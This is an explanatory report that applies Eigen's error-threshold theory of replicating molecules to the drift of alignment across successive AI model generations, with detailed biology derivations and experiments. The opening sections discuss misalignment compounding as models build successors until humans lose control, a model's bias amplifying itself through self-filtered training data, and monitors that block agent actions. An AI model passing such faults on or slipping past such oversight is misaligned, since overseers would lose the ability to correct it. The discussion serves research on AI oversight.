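# Error thresholds in replicating systems and the drift of alignment across AI generations

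## What it means for one AI system to pass its alignment to the next

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or overseers intend. Developers work on it one model at a time. They train a system, test how it behaves, and try to correct the faults they find before releasing it. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Now AI systems write much of the code behind the next system, produce or filter some of its training data, and help grade its tests. A fault in one system can therefore reach its successor without anyone deciding that it should.

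Each handover of alignment from one AI system to the next is a kind of copying, and copying sometimes introduces errors. Biologists have asked whether small errors add up as genes are copied, and researchers who study culture have asked the same about skills and stories. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has asked it about the alignment of its own models. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a future in which AI systems design their own successors, and leaves open whether alignment would hold. The models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they found none. Alternatively, the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood each time, until people lose control.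 Anthropic added that developers may be unable to build the tools that would show which of these is happening.

### How much of the work AI systems already do

Two figures support the premise that AI systems help to build their successors. Both are self-reported: Anthropic measured Anthropic.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative, because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure only quantity. The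 codebase also contains much besides the programs that train models, so Claude's share of the code that shapes a successor's behaviour could be higher or lower than 80%.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, reports that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their next versions. By the company's index, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. Raj's news report on the post, *AI is now building AI*, gives the February share as under 1% and explains that the scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "lead" level, just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from start to finish on a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level below that, where the AI does large chunks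 under close human direction. Claude worked with full autonomy in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

Anthropic chose the measure behind the 26% figure and used its own model to do the rating, which affects how far the figure can be trusted. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude then studied how staff and AI systems carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

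METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which rests on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to AP's summary (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports the uncertainty range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and METR's judgement that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the gain. That is consistent with a large role for Claude, but it doesn't confirm either percentage, because the percentages are shares of the work and METR estimated a rate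 of progress.

AI systems can influence their successors through training data as well as code. Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler in the period of GPT-4, argued that data was the more dangerous channel, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from what it learns from and rather little from its architecture. Developers were already using language models to curate training data, and text by earlier models had probably entered the training sets of later ones. Models have also begun to do alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents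 closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Lineages, generations and copying fidelity

Alignment, as defined above, is a relation between a system and what certain people intend. It is a matter of degree, and a system can be more aligned in one kind of task than in another. Corrigibility is a narrower property, a system's disposition to accept and help with correction by its overseers. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. It might serve its developers' present aims very well and still resist a change to those aims, or it might often misread its instructions and yet not resist retraining at all.

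A generation is one step from a system to a successor that developers build from it, with its help, or on its outputs. If a model rewrites its own training data five times and developers retrain it each time, that makes five generations, even if they release only one new version. A lineage is a series of systems, each of which passes something on to the next. Alignment drift is gradual change in a lineage's alignment over successive modifications, whatever the cause.

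Copying fidelity, written Q, is the probability that a copy is free of error in the respect that matters. For alignment, a step counts as faithful if the successor pursues what its overseers intend as well as its predecessor did. Other differences don't count as errors. Developers build the successor to be more capable, often with fresh weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so almost everything else about it may change.

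Selection is any process by which some variants leave more copies than others. It doesn't require a struggle or intent. A developer selects by training four candidate models and building the next system on only one of them, or by training on one model's outputs just because they are cheaper to use.

Most tests examine a model within one generation. Pope and his co-workers distinguished a model's first-order values, its ability to satisfy people in a single interaction, from its second-order values, its ability to stay aligned over many rounds of interaction and learning. A model may satisfy people in a single interaction without any training in recovering from drift.

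### The arithmetic of unchecked loss

Take a lineage whose first system is aligned, and suppose that each generation copies this faithfully with probability Q. Suppose also that nothing removes bad copies and that an error, once made, stays. The chance that alignment is intact after one generation is Q. After two it is Q × Q, and after n generations

intact share = Qⁿ.

With Q at 99%, the intact share is 0.99¹⁰⁰ after a hundred generations, or about 37%. It passes one half at generation 69.

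| Fidelity per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The 37% recurs because, when the error rate 1 − Q is small, a lineage's chance of intact alignment always falls to about 1/e of its starting value, with e ≈ 2.718, after 1/(1 − Q) generations. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes this decline take ten times as many generations, but only 100% fidelity prevents it entirely. The same formula gives the fidelity needed to meet a target. For a 90% chance of intact alignment after a hundred generations, the error rate can be no higher than about one in 950 steps.

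The 37% share can be read in two ways. Among a thousand separate lineages, about 370 would still be intact at generation 100. For a company with a single line of flagship models, 37% is the probability that its one lineage is still intact. How soon a lineage reaches generation 100 depends on what counts as a generation. Anthropic's chart of its own code output marks fewer than ten model releases up to mid-2026, and with 99% fidelity per generation, a lineage has about a 90% chance of being intact after ten generations. Rounds of automatic retraining could reach a hundred generations far sooner.

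The formula also treats alignment as all or nothing. If alignment is instead a quantity, and each generation keeps 99% of what the last one had, the curve is the same. But if each generation moves alignment up or down at random, by equal amounts on average, a lineage's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. After a hundred generations that distance would be ten steps, and some lineages would be better aligned than when they began.

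A constant Q is a further simplification, and Pope's main example shows how it could fail. In this example, a model rewrites its own training data to improve the quality, partly by deleting whatever it finds factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it will keep a little too much of the hostile text about that group and delete a little too much of the friendly text. The next model learns from the result, becomes more biased, and filters more harshly. Each error makes the next one more likely, so the lineage deteriorates faster than Qⁿ. Fidelity could also rise along a lineage, for instance if more capable systems give developers better tools for checking their successors.

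### Selection, attraction and repair

Genes and alphabets have lasted through far more copying than the table seems to allow, so the formula must leave something out. Three things could explain the difference, and a monastery that copies a long manuscript over several centuries can have all of them.

Suppose first that the readers throw out garbled copies and have new ones made from those that still make sense. This selection preserves the text because bad copies are not copied again, even though the scribes are no more careful than before and nobody corrects their mistakes. It works only if there are several copies, they differ, and the readers can recognise the differences that matter. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection can no longer maintain a favoured sequence once the error rate is too high.

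Now suppose that no one discards anything, but the scribes know the language well. One of them slips and writes a word in an odd spelling. The next expects the usual spelling and restores it without noticing. This is an example of attraction, in which what learners bring to the task pulls copies towards the same state. A learner's inductive bias is what it tends to conclude when its data leave the answer open, and an attractor is the state towards which repeated copying tends, whatever the starting point. An attractor need not be the original. If the author chose a rare word on purpose, the same habit will replace it with a common one, which is why editors of ancient texts, faced with two versions of a line, often prefer the more difficult one. In AI development the pull would come from the training method and from the body of human text that successive models share, and it could lead towards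 alignment or away from it.

Repair is any step that detects an inherited error and restores the intended state. In the monastery, a corrector compares the new copy with an older manuscript, scrapes out the mistakes and writes in the right words. He needs some record of what the text should be, and the power to change the copy. With AI systems, the corrector may be a developer who finds a fault during an evaluation and retrains the model, or perhaps a corrigible system that helps correct its own successor. The same test can serve for selection, if the developer discards a model that fails, or for repair, if the developer retrains the model until the fault is gone.

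Blocking an agent's harmful action does not change the agent. Raj reported that an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research agents on its most-used internal platform, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions the company analysed for August 2026. Such a block may keep a harmful edit out of the next model's training code, and to that extent it raises Q.

To add a restoring step to the formula, suppose that a lineage that has lost its alignment regains it with probability r in each generation. The intact share then settles at r/(r + 1 − Q), where losses and recoveries balance, instead of sinking towards zero. If Q is 99% and r is 10%, a value chosen only for illustration, the intact share is about 91% after a hundred generations and after ten thousand. If r is 1%, it settles at one half. The result is the same whether r represents a corrector's work or the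 pull of an attractor that happens to lie where the developers want it.

This report discusses selection first, because Eigen worked out its limit exactly. It then discusses attraction, with the evidence from human culture and chains of learners, followed by the evidence on what AI models inherit from one another, and then repair.

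## Eigen's error threshold and its derivation

Life may have begun with molecules that replicated without a cell around them. The usual candidate is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, written A, U, G and C. Because A pairs with U and G with C, one chain can serve as the template for another. The wrong blocks sometimes pair, and the earliest molecules would have had nothing to correct these errors. Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, asked how long a self-replicating chain can be before such errors destroy the information in its sequence.

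Length matters because chance is very unlikely to produce a long message once, let alone again after it is lost. A chain of 99 symbols, enough to encode 33 amino acids of a protein, has about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible sequences. Eigen estimated that all the oceans, if thickened with protein to a viscous soup, would hold only about 10⁴² molecules. A useful sequence that did arise would therefore have to persist through copying.

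### The two-class model

The simplest model divides the population into two classes. The master sequence replicates fastest, and every other sequence counts as a mutant. All mutants replicate at the same speed. Real molecules vary much more, and the threshold depends on how they vary, but this model is enough to show the mechanism.

For every copy that a mutant leaves, the master leaves σ copies. The copying process gets each symbol right with probability q, independently of the others, so a chain of L symbols comes out free of error with probability

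Q = q^L.

This is the copying fidelity from the previous section, except that it now depends on the length of the message. The population stays constant because surplus molecules are removed at random. The model also ignores back mutation, in which a second error turns a mutant back into the master, because an error in a long chain rarely hits exactly the right symbol and restores it.

Let x be the master's share of the population, so that mutants make up the remaining 1 − x. In one round of copying, the average molecule leaves

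σx + (1 − x) = 1 + (σ − 1)x

copies. Only masters can produce masters, and only when they copy without error, so the number of new masters per molecule is σQx. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the master's share in the next round:

x′ = σQx / (1 + (σ − 1)x).

When the master is rare, x is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1, so each round multiplies the master's share by σQ. If σQ is greater than 1, the master spreads. As it does, the average output of the population rises, and the master's lead over that average shrinks. The share stops changing when x′ = x, which requires 1 + (σ − 1)x = σQ, and therefore

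x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

This share is positive only if σQ > 1, so the error threshold is σQ = 1. Below it, the master dies out, even in a population that began with only masters. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains the threshold using a "replacement rate", the number of offspring a type leaves multiplied by the fraction that escape mutation. The master persists if its *faithful* copies outnumber the copies a mutant leaves in the same time.

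The limit on length follows by putting q^L in place of Q. The condition σq^L > 1 becomes

L < ln σ / (−ln q) ≈ ln σ / (1 − q),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the approximation holds when errors are rare. Since L(1 − q) is the average number of errors in a copy, the condition can also be put this way: a copy must contain fewer than ln σ errors on average. A master that replicates ten times as fast as its mutants can tolerate about 2.3 errors per copy.

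These formulas agree with the published ones, though the form differs slightly. Schuster's review *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes* gives the master's share as (Q − 1/σ)/(1 − 1/σ), and multiplying top and bottom by σ yields the expression above. Schuster works in continuous time, but Wilke notes in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (2005) that a model with separate rounds reaches the same steady state. Eigen's 1971 paper doesn't use σ. It gives the maximum length as |ln Q_min|/(1 − q), where Q_min is the lowest fidelity at which the master survives. In the two-class model, Q_min is 1/σ.

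### A worked example

Suppose the master replicates ten times as fast as its mutants (σ = 10) and copying gets one symbol in a thousand wrong (q = 0.999). Whether the master persists then depends only on its length.

| Length L | Fidelity Q | σQ | Master's share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.05 | 89% |
| 500 | 61% | 6.06 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.68 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.35 | 4% |
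| 2,300 | 10% | 1.001 | 0.02% |
| 2,400 | 9% | 0.91 | 0 |

The limit is ln 10/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. At 2,400 symbols the master is lost, and once it is rare, its share shrinks by about 9% each round.

At a length of 1,000, a balanced population of 1,000 molecules contains 297 masters and 703 mutants. The masters leave 2,970 copies, of which about 1,092 are faithful, and the mutants leave 703. Masters therefore make up 1,092 of the 3,673 new molecules, the same 29.7% as before, and removing the surplus restores the original population.

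In this example, nearly two thirds of the master's copies contain errors, but its share never falls. Selection makes up for the losses because the intact copies multiply faster. Without selection, the intact share of a lineage copied with 37% fidelity would be Qⁿ, or about 0.005% after ten generations.

In the same example, a faster master raises the limit only slowly. If σ rises from 10 to 100, the limit goes from about 2,300 symbols to 4,600, and each further tenfold increase in σ adds another 2,300. With σ still at 10, cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 symbols to one in 10,000 multiplies the limit by ten, to about 23,000. The master would have to replicate ten billion times as fast as its mutants to reach that length through speed alone.

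Eigen drew the same conclusion. The advantage enters the limit only as a logarithm, so copying has to become more accurate as the message grows. He added that the advantage does restrict the length when it is small. With q still at 0.999, a master that replicates 1% faster than its mutants can be only about ten symbols long, so even a short message needs very accurate copying if its advantage is small. At 10% faster, the master can have 95 symbols. For small advantages, the permitted length is roughly proportional to the master's percentage lead, but it grows more slowly as the lead gets larger.

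### The cloud around the master

At a length of 1,000, seven in ten molecules in the example are mutants. About 33% of the population has one error, 20% has two, and 17% has three or more. The master is still by far the most common single sequence. Each of its 1,000 symbols can change into any of three others, so the molecules with one error are spread over 3,000 sequences, each making up about 0.01% of the population.

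Eigen and Schuster later named such a cloud of related mutants a quasispecies. The mutants replicate too slowly to persist in competition with the master, but errors in copying the master keep producing new ones. The cloud stabilizes when copying errors produce mutants as fast as selection removes them.

Wilke argues that this is mathematically the same as the mutation–selection balance that population geneticists had known since the early twentieth century. Earlier work on that balance had mostly dealt with one or two positions in a genome. In Wilke's view, Eigen's contribution was to study long sequences at any error rate, where the threshold appears.

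The cloud is also where improvements come from. A population that copied perfectly would end up with only masters, and nothing better could arise in it. Eigen therefore thought that the best fidelity for further evolution was just above the minimum needed to preserve what the population had gained. His argument is about finding faster replicators, and it gives no reason to want errors in a message that needs no improvement.

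Beyond the threshold, the cloud of mutants no longer stays centered on the master copy. Eigen and Schuster wrote in 1977 that the information in the master copy will "disintegrate irreversibly leading to an error catastrophe" (quoted in Altenberg 2019, *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*). The master's share falls more gradually than the name suggests, and in the table it has already dropped to 4% at a length of 2,000. Bull and colleagues stress this gradual approach and distinguish an error catastrophe from extinction, since the molecules go on replicating as before. A population dies out when even its best type cannot replace itself, which depends on absolute rates of reproduction, whereas the threshold depends only on how the master and the mutants compare.

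"Lost" needs a qualification too, because back mutation sometimes happens. Schuster computed the full model, including every possible mutation, for chains of 50 symbols in a two-letter alphabet, with a master that replicates ten times as fast as the rest. The two-class formula puts the threshold at an error rate of about 4.5% per symbol. In the full computation, the population changes sharply at about the same rate. Beyond it, all 2⁵⁰ sequences, including the master, are equally common, each with a share of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a molecule's ancestry no longer helps predict its sequence. Schuster calls the close agreement between the approximation and the full solution fortuitous, though many examples have confirmed it. Bull and colleagues add that there is no strict threshold if any back mutation occurs, though the behaviour comes ever closer to one as back mutation becomes rarer.

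### Eigen's paradox

To apply the limit to the origin of life, Eigen needed a value for q when RNA is copied without enzymes, the proteins that speed up and control reactions in modern cells. He used measurements of how strongly symbols in short RNA chains bind to right and wrong partners. He concluded that the average accuracy would hardly reach 0.99 per symbol even under the best conditions. It would probably be well below that for A–U pairs and perhaps somewhat above it for G–C pairs. At 0.99, a chain of 100 symbols has a fidelity of about 37%, so the master has to replicate more than 2.7 times as fast as its mutants.

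Eigen also had reason to doubt that the master could have so large a lead. Accurate pairing requires low temperatures, but the two strands then stick together after copying, and neither can serve as a template again until they separate. Early replication would have had to wait for temperature swings, which Eigen thought would have left little room for one sequence to replicate much faster than another. He put the limit for reproducible copying without enzymes at 30 to 100 symbols.

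A hundred symbols is very little. Transfer RNA, the small molecule that brings amino acids to the place where a cell builds its proteins, is 70 to 80 symbols long, so a hundred symbols could spell out only one such molecule. They could instead encode about 33 amino acids, but most natural proteins are considerably longer. Encoding an accurate copying enzyme would take many more symbols, even without counting the machinery that turns the code into protein.

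Eigen's paradox is that a long genome needs an accurate copying enzyme, but only a long genome can encode one. Modern cells can maintain long genomes because they have enzymes that check and correct the new strand, but the genes for those enzymes are part of the genome they protect.

Dividing the message among several short molecules, each under the length limit, does not preserve it if the molecules replicate independently and compete for the same resources. Selection favors the fastest replicator, which displaces the others, and their parts of the message are lost.

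Eigen's answer was the hypercycle, which he introduced in the 1971 paper and worked out with Schuster later in the decade. In a three-member hypercycle, molecule A catalyses the copying of molecule B, B catalyses the copying of C, and C that of A. Each member depends on the others through the loop, so none can displace them without slowing its own replication. Schuster calls the hypercycle the simplest arrangement that suppresses competition between replicators and keeps them together through mutual dependence. The error threshold still limits the length of each member, but ten members of 100 symbols each would together hold 1,000.

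A hypercycle keeps its members from outcompeting one another, but selection among variants of a single member can still destroy it. Molecule B spreads according to how well A copies it, and helping C gives B no immediate advantage. Suppose a copying error produces a variant of B that A copies a little faster but that does nothing for C. This variant, a parasite, displaces B. C then loses its catalyst and declines, followed by A, and the parasite eventually loses the molecule that was copying it. Because mutation can produce such variants of B at any time, a well-mixed hypercycle has no lasting protection against them.

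Enclosing the molecules in compartments would help control parasites. In the stochastic corrector model, which Eörs Szathmáry and others developed, small sets of molecules live inside droplets or primitive cells that grow and divide. A compartment full of parasites grows slowly because too few of its molecules do useful work. When a compartment divides, its contents fall randomly into the two halves, so some new compartments receive a good mixture, grow faster and replace the rest. Selection between compartments can then hold back the parasites that selection within them favours. However, the model also assumes that compartments able to grow and divide already existed.

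Another response is to question the limit of 100 symbols. In 2005, Ádám Kun, Mauro Santos and Szathmáry examined how much real ribozymes, RNA molecules that work as catalysts, can change before they stop functioning. They concluded that at one error per thousand symbols, an RNA organism could maintain a genome of more than 7,000 symbols. The two-class formula would allow this only if the master replicated about 1,100 times as fast as its mutants. Bull and colleagues attribute the higher limit partly to neutrality, meaning that many changes to an RNA molecule don't affect its function. If only the function has to survive, such changes don't count as errors, and the effective Q is higher than q^L.

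How far this relaxes the paradox depends on the error rate. An error rate of one in a thousand is ten times lower than Eigen's estimate for unaided pairing, so the argument depends on a molecule that already improves copying. But the first step is still smaller, because an early catalyst that copied RNA only moderately well could have supported a longer genome, which would have had room to encode a better catalyst, and so on.

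### Infinite and finite populations

The derivation doesn't include the number of molecules. It treats the master's share x as an exact fraction that changes by a fixed rule, as it would in an infinitely large population. In this sense the error threshold is deterministic, and Wilke notes that its position depends only weakly on population size. Above the threshold, adding more molecules doesn't prevent the loss of the master, because each round removes the same fraction of its share however many copies there are.

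Real populations are finite, so the frequencies of their variants also change by chance, which is called genetic drift. If two variants replicate equally fast and only some of the copies survive each round, their shares rise and fall at random until one variant disappears. Drift can also remove a variant that selection favours, if there are few copies of it.

For example, a master 2,000 symbols long is safely below the threshold, with an equilibrium share of 4%. A population of 1,000 molecules would contain about 39 masters, and the chance that none of them leaves a surviving faithful copy in a given round is practically zero. A population of 50 would contain only two masters on average. If the next 50 molecules are drawn at random from all the new copies, the chance that none of them is a master is about 14%, and without back mutation a lost master doesn't return.

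Biologists call the repetition of such losses Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Suppose each further error slows replication slightly. Once chance has removed the last error-free molecule, the best remaining ones have a single error. They lose copies to mutation just as the master did, and eventually chance removes them too. Each loss is one click of the ratchet, and the population declines step by step, even at an error rate that an infinite population could withstand indefinitely.

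A larger population slows the ratchet, and an infinite one would stop it, but population size has almost no effect on the threshold. More accurate copying helps with both. In practice the two processes can be hard to tell apart near the threshold, because the master is rare there and can easily be lost by chance. For this reason, Bull and colleagues describe the transition as less sharp in finite populations. Below the threshold, random events will eventually remove a master that back mutation cannot restore, but above it the loss is much faster because selection also works against the master.

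Population size also determines whether a cloud of mutants exists. Let N be the number of molecules and μ the probability that a copy contains an error. When N × μ is well above 1, several mutants exist at any time and a finite population behaves much like an infinite one. When it is well below 1, each mutation either disappears or takes over before the next one arises. The population then consists of a single type that occasionally changes, and the smaller N is, the less reliably selection keeps that type fit. In a population of one, selection cannot act, so the chance of an intact message falls as Qⁿ, however large σ is.

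## When the threshold is sharp, gradual or absent, and what experiments show

In the two-class model, every mutant replicates at the same speed, however many errors it carries. A fitness landscape assigns a replication rate to every possible variant, and this one is usually called the single peak because the master replicates faster than all the others, which share one rate. Wilke complains that most theorists after Eigen studied only this landscape, and that many readers now take its sharp threshold for a general prediction of the theory. On other landscapes, the threshold can move, become gradual or disappear.

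### A peak and a slope

Suppose instead that each error lowers the rate of replication by the same factor. In this multiplicative landscape, a molecule with one error might replicate half as fast as the master, and one with two errors a quarter as fast. Let U be the average number of new mutations per copy, and s the fraction of its replication rate that a molecule loses with each error. In each round, selection cuts the average number of errors per molecule by a fraction s, and copying adds U. The average therefore settles at U/s, and the share of molecules with no errors is exp(−U/s), if the message is long and back mutation is negligible.

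| Mutations per copy, U | Master's share on a single peak (σ = 10) | Master's share when each error halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 37% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.005% |

The master sequence disappears on the single peak at a mutation rate of U = ln 10, or about 2.3. On the slope, it keeps getting rarer as U rises but never disappears.

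The two cases differ because further errors harm a mutant on the slope but not on the plain around a single peak. On the plain, copying errors therefore hold back only the master. On the slope, a molecule with one error loses the same fraction of its copies to new errors as the master does. Since the master replicates faster, it stays ahead at any error rate.

That result holds for an infinite population. At U = 5, only one molecule in about 22,000 is a master, and a population of a thousand would soon lose it by chance. Muller's ratchet would then keep lowering the population's fitness, so a population can lose its information even on a landscape without a threshold.

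Biologists use "error threshold" for several events. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, list four that earlier theorists had distinguished: a sharp change in average fitness, the loss of the fittest sequence, the point beyond which more mutation no longer lowers fitness, and a sharp change in some trait. On a fitness landscape with a single peak, all four happen at the same error rate. On other landscapes they can happen at different rates, and Bull and colleagues add that one landscape may contain a hierarchy of several thresholds. A population could lose one part of its genetic information at a low error rate and keep another part until the rate is much higher.

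### Whether lethal mutants abolish the threshold

The single-peak landscape is also unrealistic because it treats all mutants as viable, whereas many mutations in real organisms are lethal. If every mutation were lethal, the master sequence would have no competitors, and mutants could never displace it in a population of constant size.

Wilke argued in 2005 that a threshold cannot exist in any landscape with lethal genotypes. On a single peak, mutants outcompete the fittest genotype because there are so many of them, but dead mutants don't compete. He reasoned that if mutation pushes molecules down the slope until they are dead, a few living ones will always remain at the top. His argument assumed that the population is infinite and that its size stays constant whatever its average fitness. He relied on a 1993 paper by Wagner and Krall for the proof.

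Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that Wagner and Krall had studied genotypes arranged in a single chain, each able to mutate only into the next. A real sequence can mutate into a great many others and can pick up several errors in one copying, and under those conditions Wagner and Krall's conclusion fails. For example, the master from the previous section has σ = 10, one error per thousand symbols and a limit of about 2,300 symbols. If changes at half of the positions are always lethal, any molecule, master or mutant, leaves a living copy only if it copies those positions correctly. Both lose the same fraction of their copies this way, so the comparison between them depends on the other half. The limit of 2,300 then applies only to the non-lethal positions, so the threshold still exists, but at a total length of about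 4,600 symbols.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg point out that such fixed lethal positions can be left out of the model, and they made a harder assumption, scattering lethal sequences at random over all possible sequences in a two-letter alphabet. They then asked whether the master could outgrow the surviving one-error mutants, whose copies can stay one error away from the master by repairing that error and making another. By this test, the threshold vanishes only when almost all mutants are lethal. For a chain of 100 symbols whose master replicates twice as fast as its one-error mutants, more than 98% of mutants would have to be lethal. Passing the test is necessary for the master's survival but doesn't guarantee it, so the real requirement could be stricter.

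When they included back mutation, they found that high lethality created a threshold in the multiplicative landscape, which otherwise has none. This is probably because most mutants on the slope are now dead, which leaves the master sequence with few living neighbours and makes its surroundings more like a single peak than a gentle slope.

So Wilke's claim is too strong as a general statement. He made it while arguing that drugs which kill a virus by raising its mutation rate do something other than push it over Eigen's threshold. That argument depends on the difference between losing a sequence and losing a population, and it doesn't need the claim about lethal mutants.

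### Survival of the flattest

Landscapes also differ in how many mutations are neutral. Let ν be the neutral share. A copy then receives U(1 − ν) harmful mutations on average. If they fall independently, the chance that it receives none is exp(−U(1 − ν)). Once mutation and selection balance, the fittest class keeps a constant share of the population, so its unharmed copies must just keep pace with the population's average output. Therefore

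mean fitness ≈ σ·exp(−U(1 − ν)).

With ν = 0, mutation reduces the population's fitness by a fraction 1 − e^(−U) from its best possible value. Population geneticists call this the Haldane–Muller principle. The reduction doesn't depend on how severe the mutations are, because milder ones each do less damage but selection removes them more slowly, so more of them build up.

Suppose two populations compete. One sits on a steep peak, with σ = 10 and no neutral mutations. The other sits on a lower, flatter peak, with σ = 6 and half of its mutations neutral.

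| Mutations per copy, U | Mean fitness, steep peak | Mean fitness, flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.07 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| 1.5 | 2.23 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.21 |

The lines cross at U = ln(10/6)/0.5, or about 1.02. Above this critical mutation rate, replicators whose best members are 40% slower displace the faster ones, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest. This rate is well below the steep peak's own error threshold, which is U = 2.3 if the surrounding plain replicates at a rate of 1.

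Eigen's threshold is a special case. If the second population has σ = 1 and all its mutations are neutral, as on the plain around a single peak, the crossing point becomes U = ln σ, where σ is the first population's value. Tejero and colleagues conclude that selection still operates past the threshold, but now favours the mutants because their tolerance of errors outweighs their slower replication.

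### Contests between programs

The first clear demonstration came from computer programs that copy themselves. In 2001, Wilke and four colleagues ran the experiment on Avida, a platform where such programs compete for processor time and mutate as they replicate. They made twelve pairs of programs, each pair descended from a common ancestor. One line adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one, and the low-mutation line became the faster replicator. They then had the two programs in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates, in populations of 3,600. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough. The rate at which it began to win ranged from 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per genome copied, with a mean of about 1.39.

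Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests with the same twelve pairs, whose programs were 54 to 272 instructions long, and varied the population from 250 to 10,000. Avida assigns each program a random priority for its first evaluation, so that they don't all reach the processor at once, and Wilke's group had used a single list of priorities for all of a pair's contests. With that list fixed, Comas and colleagues got much the same critical rates as before. With a new random list for every contest, the mean critical rate at a population of 3,600 rose to 2.05. One pair's rate fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair gave no consistent pattern. Survival of the flattest still occurred, but the critical rate depended partly on the random priorities.

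Comas and colleagues doubted that the effect could matter for real RNA viruses, which typically have about one mutation or fewer per genome copied. They treated a rate of about one as the viruses' error threshold, and most of the critical rates in their study were higher. However, the threshold depends on σ, so it need not be one mutation per copy.

A flat peak doesn't always win, either. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports that in simulated RNA replicators, steep populations beat flat ones of comparable speed in every pairing but one, where the steep population was already close to its error threshold. A population may also be able to become robust without moving to a lower peak. In *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, Mehra and Hintze (2024) simulated organisms whose genes could interact more or less strongly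 while producing the same 20 traits. When each gene affected fewer traits and each trait depended on fewer genes, a mutation did less damage, and populations could stay on the high, narrow peak at mutation rates that would otherwise have driven them off it.

### How population size changes the critical rate

Comas and colleagues found no general effect of population size. The critical rate rose with the number of programs in four pairs and fell in one, but only one of these trends remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. However, their smallest population had 250 programs, so they did not test for an effect in smaller ones.

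Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, studied smaller populations. Their sequences were 30 symbols long, in a four-letter alphabet, and could occupy a narrow peak with a fitness of 15 or a broad one with a fitness of 10. Half of each population started on each peak. They ran the simulation 2,000 times for each combination of population size and mutation rate, for up to 10,000 generations per run. They defined the critical mutation rate for each peak as the rate at which 95% of runs had lost that peak. This rate fell steeply in small populations, especially those of 100 or fewer, and an exponential curve described its relationship to population size well.

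The two results are compatible if the curve is already nearly flat at 250. The studies also measured slightly different things. Comas and colleagues recorded which of two competitors won, while Aston and colleagues recorded whether a peak had emptied, which genetic drift can cause even when selection favours the peak.

### A test in a virus

When Wilke reviewed the field in 2005, no experiment had unequivocally shown such effects in a living system. Two years later, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) did so in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, using vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus that infects livestock. They compared two populations, A and B, whose genomes differed at 54 positions. A came from a genome assembled in the laboratory, and B from a natural isolate that had long been grown in cell culture. They grew each from a single clone for about 100 generations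 in the same hamster cells, and checked that 50 more generations brought no further gain.

They then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each population by the size of the holes each clone made in a layer of cells. A contained the fittest clones but also a long tail of very unfit ones. B's clones clustered around the middle, although B was about twice as genetically variable. One would expect this pattern if mutations did B less harm.

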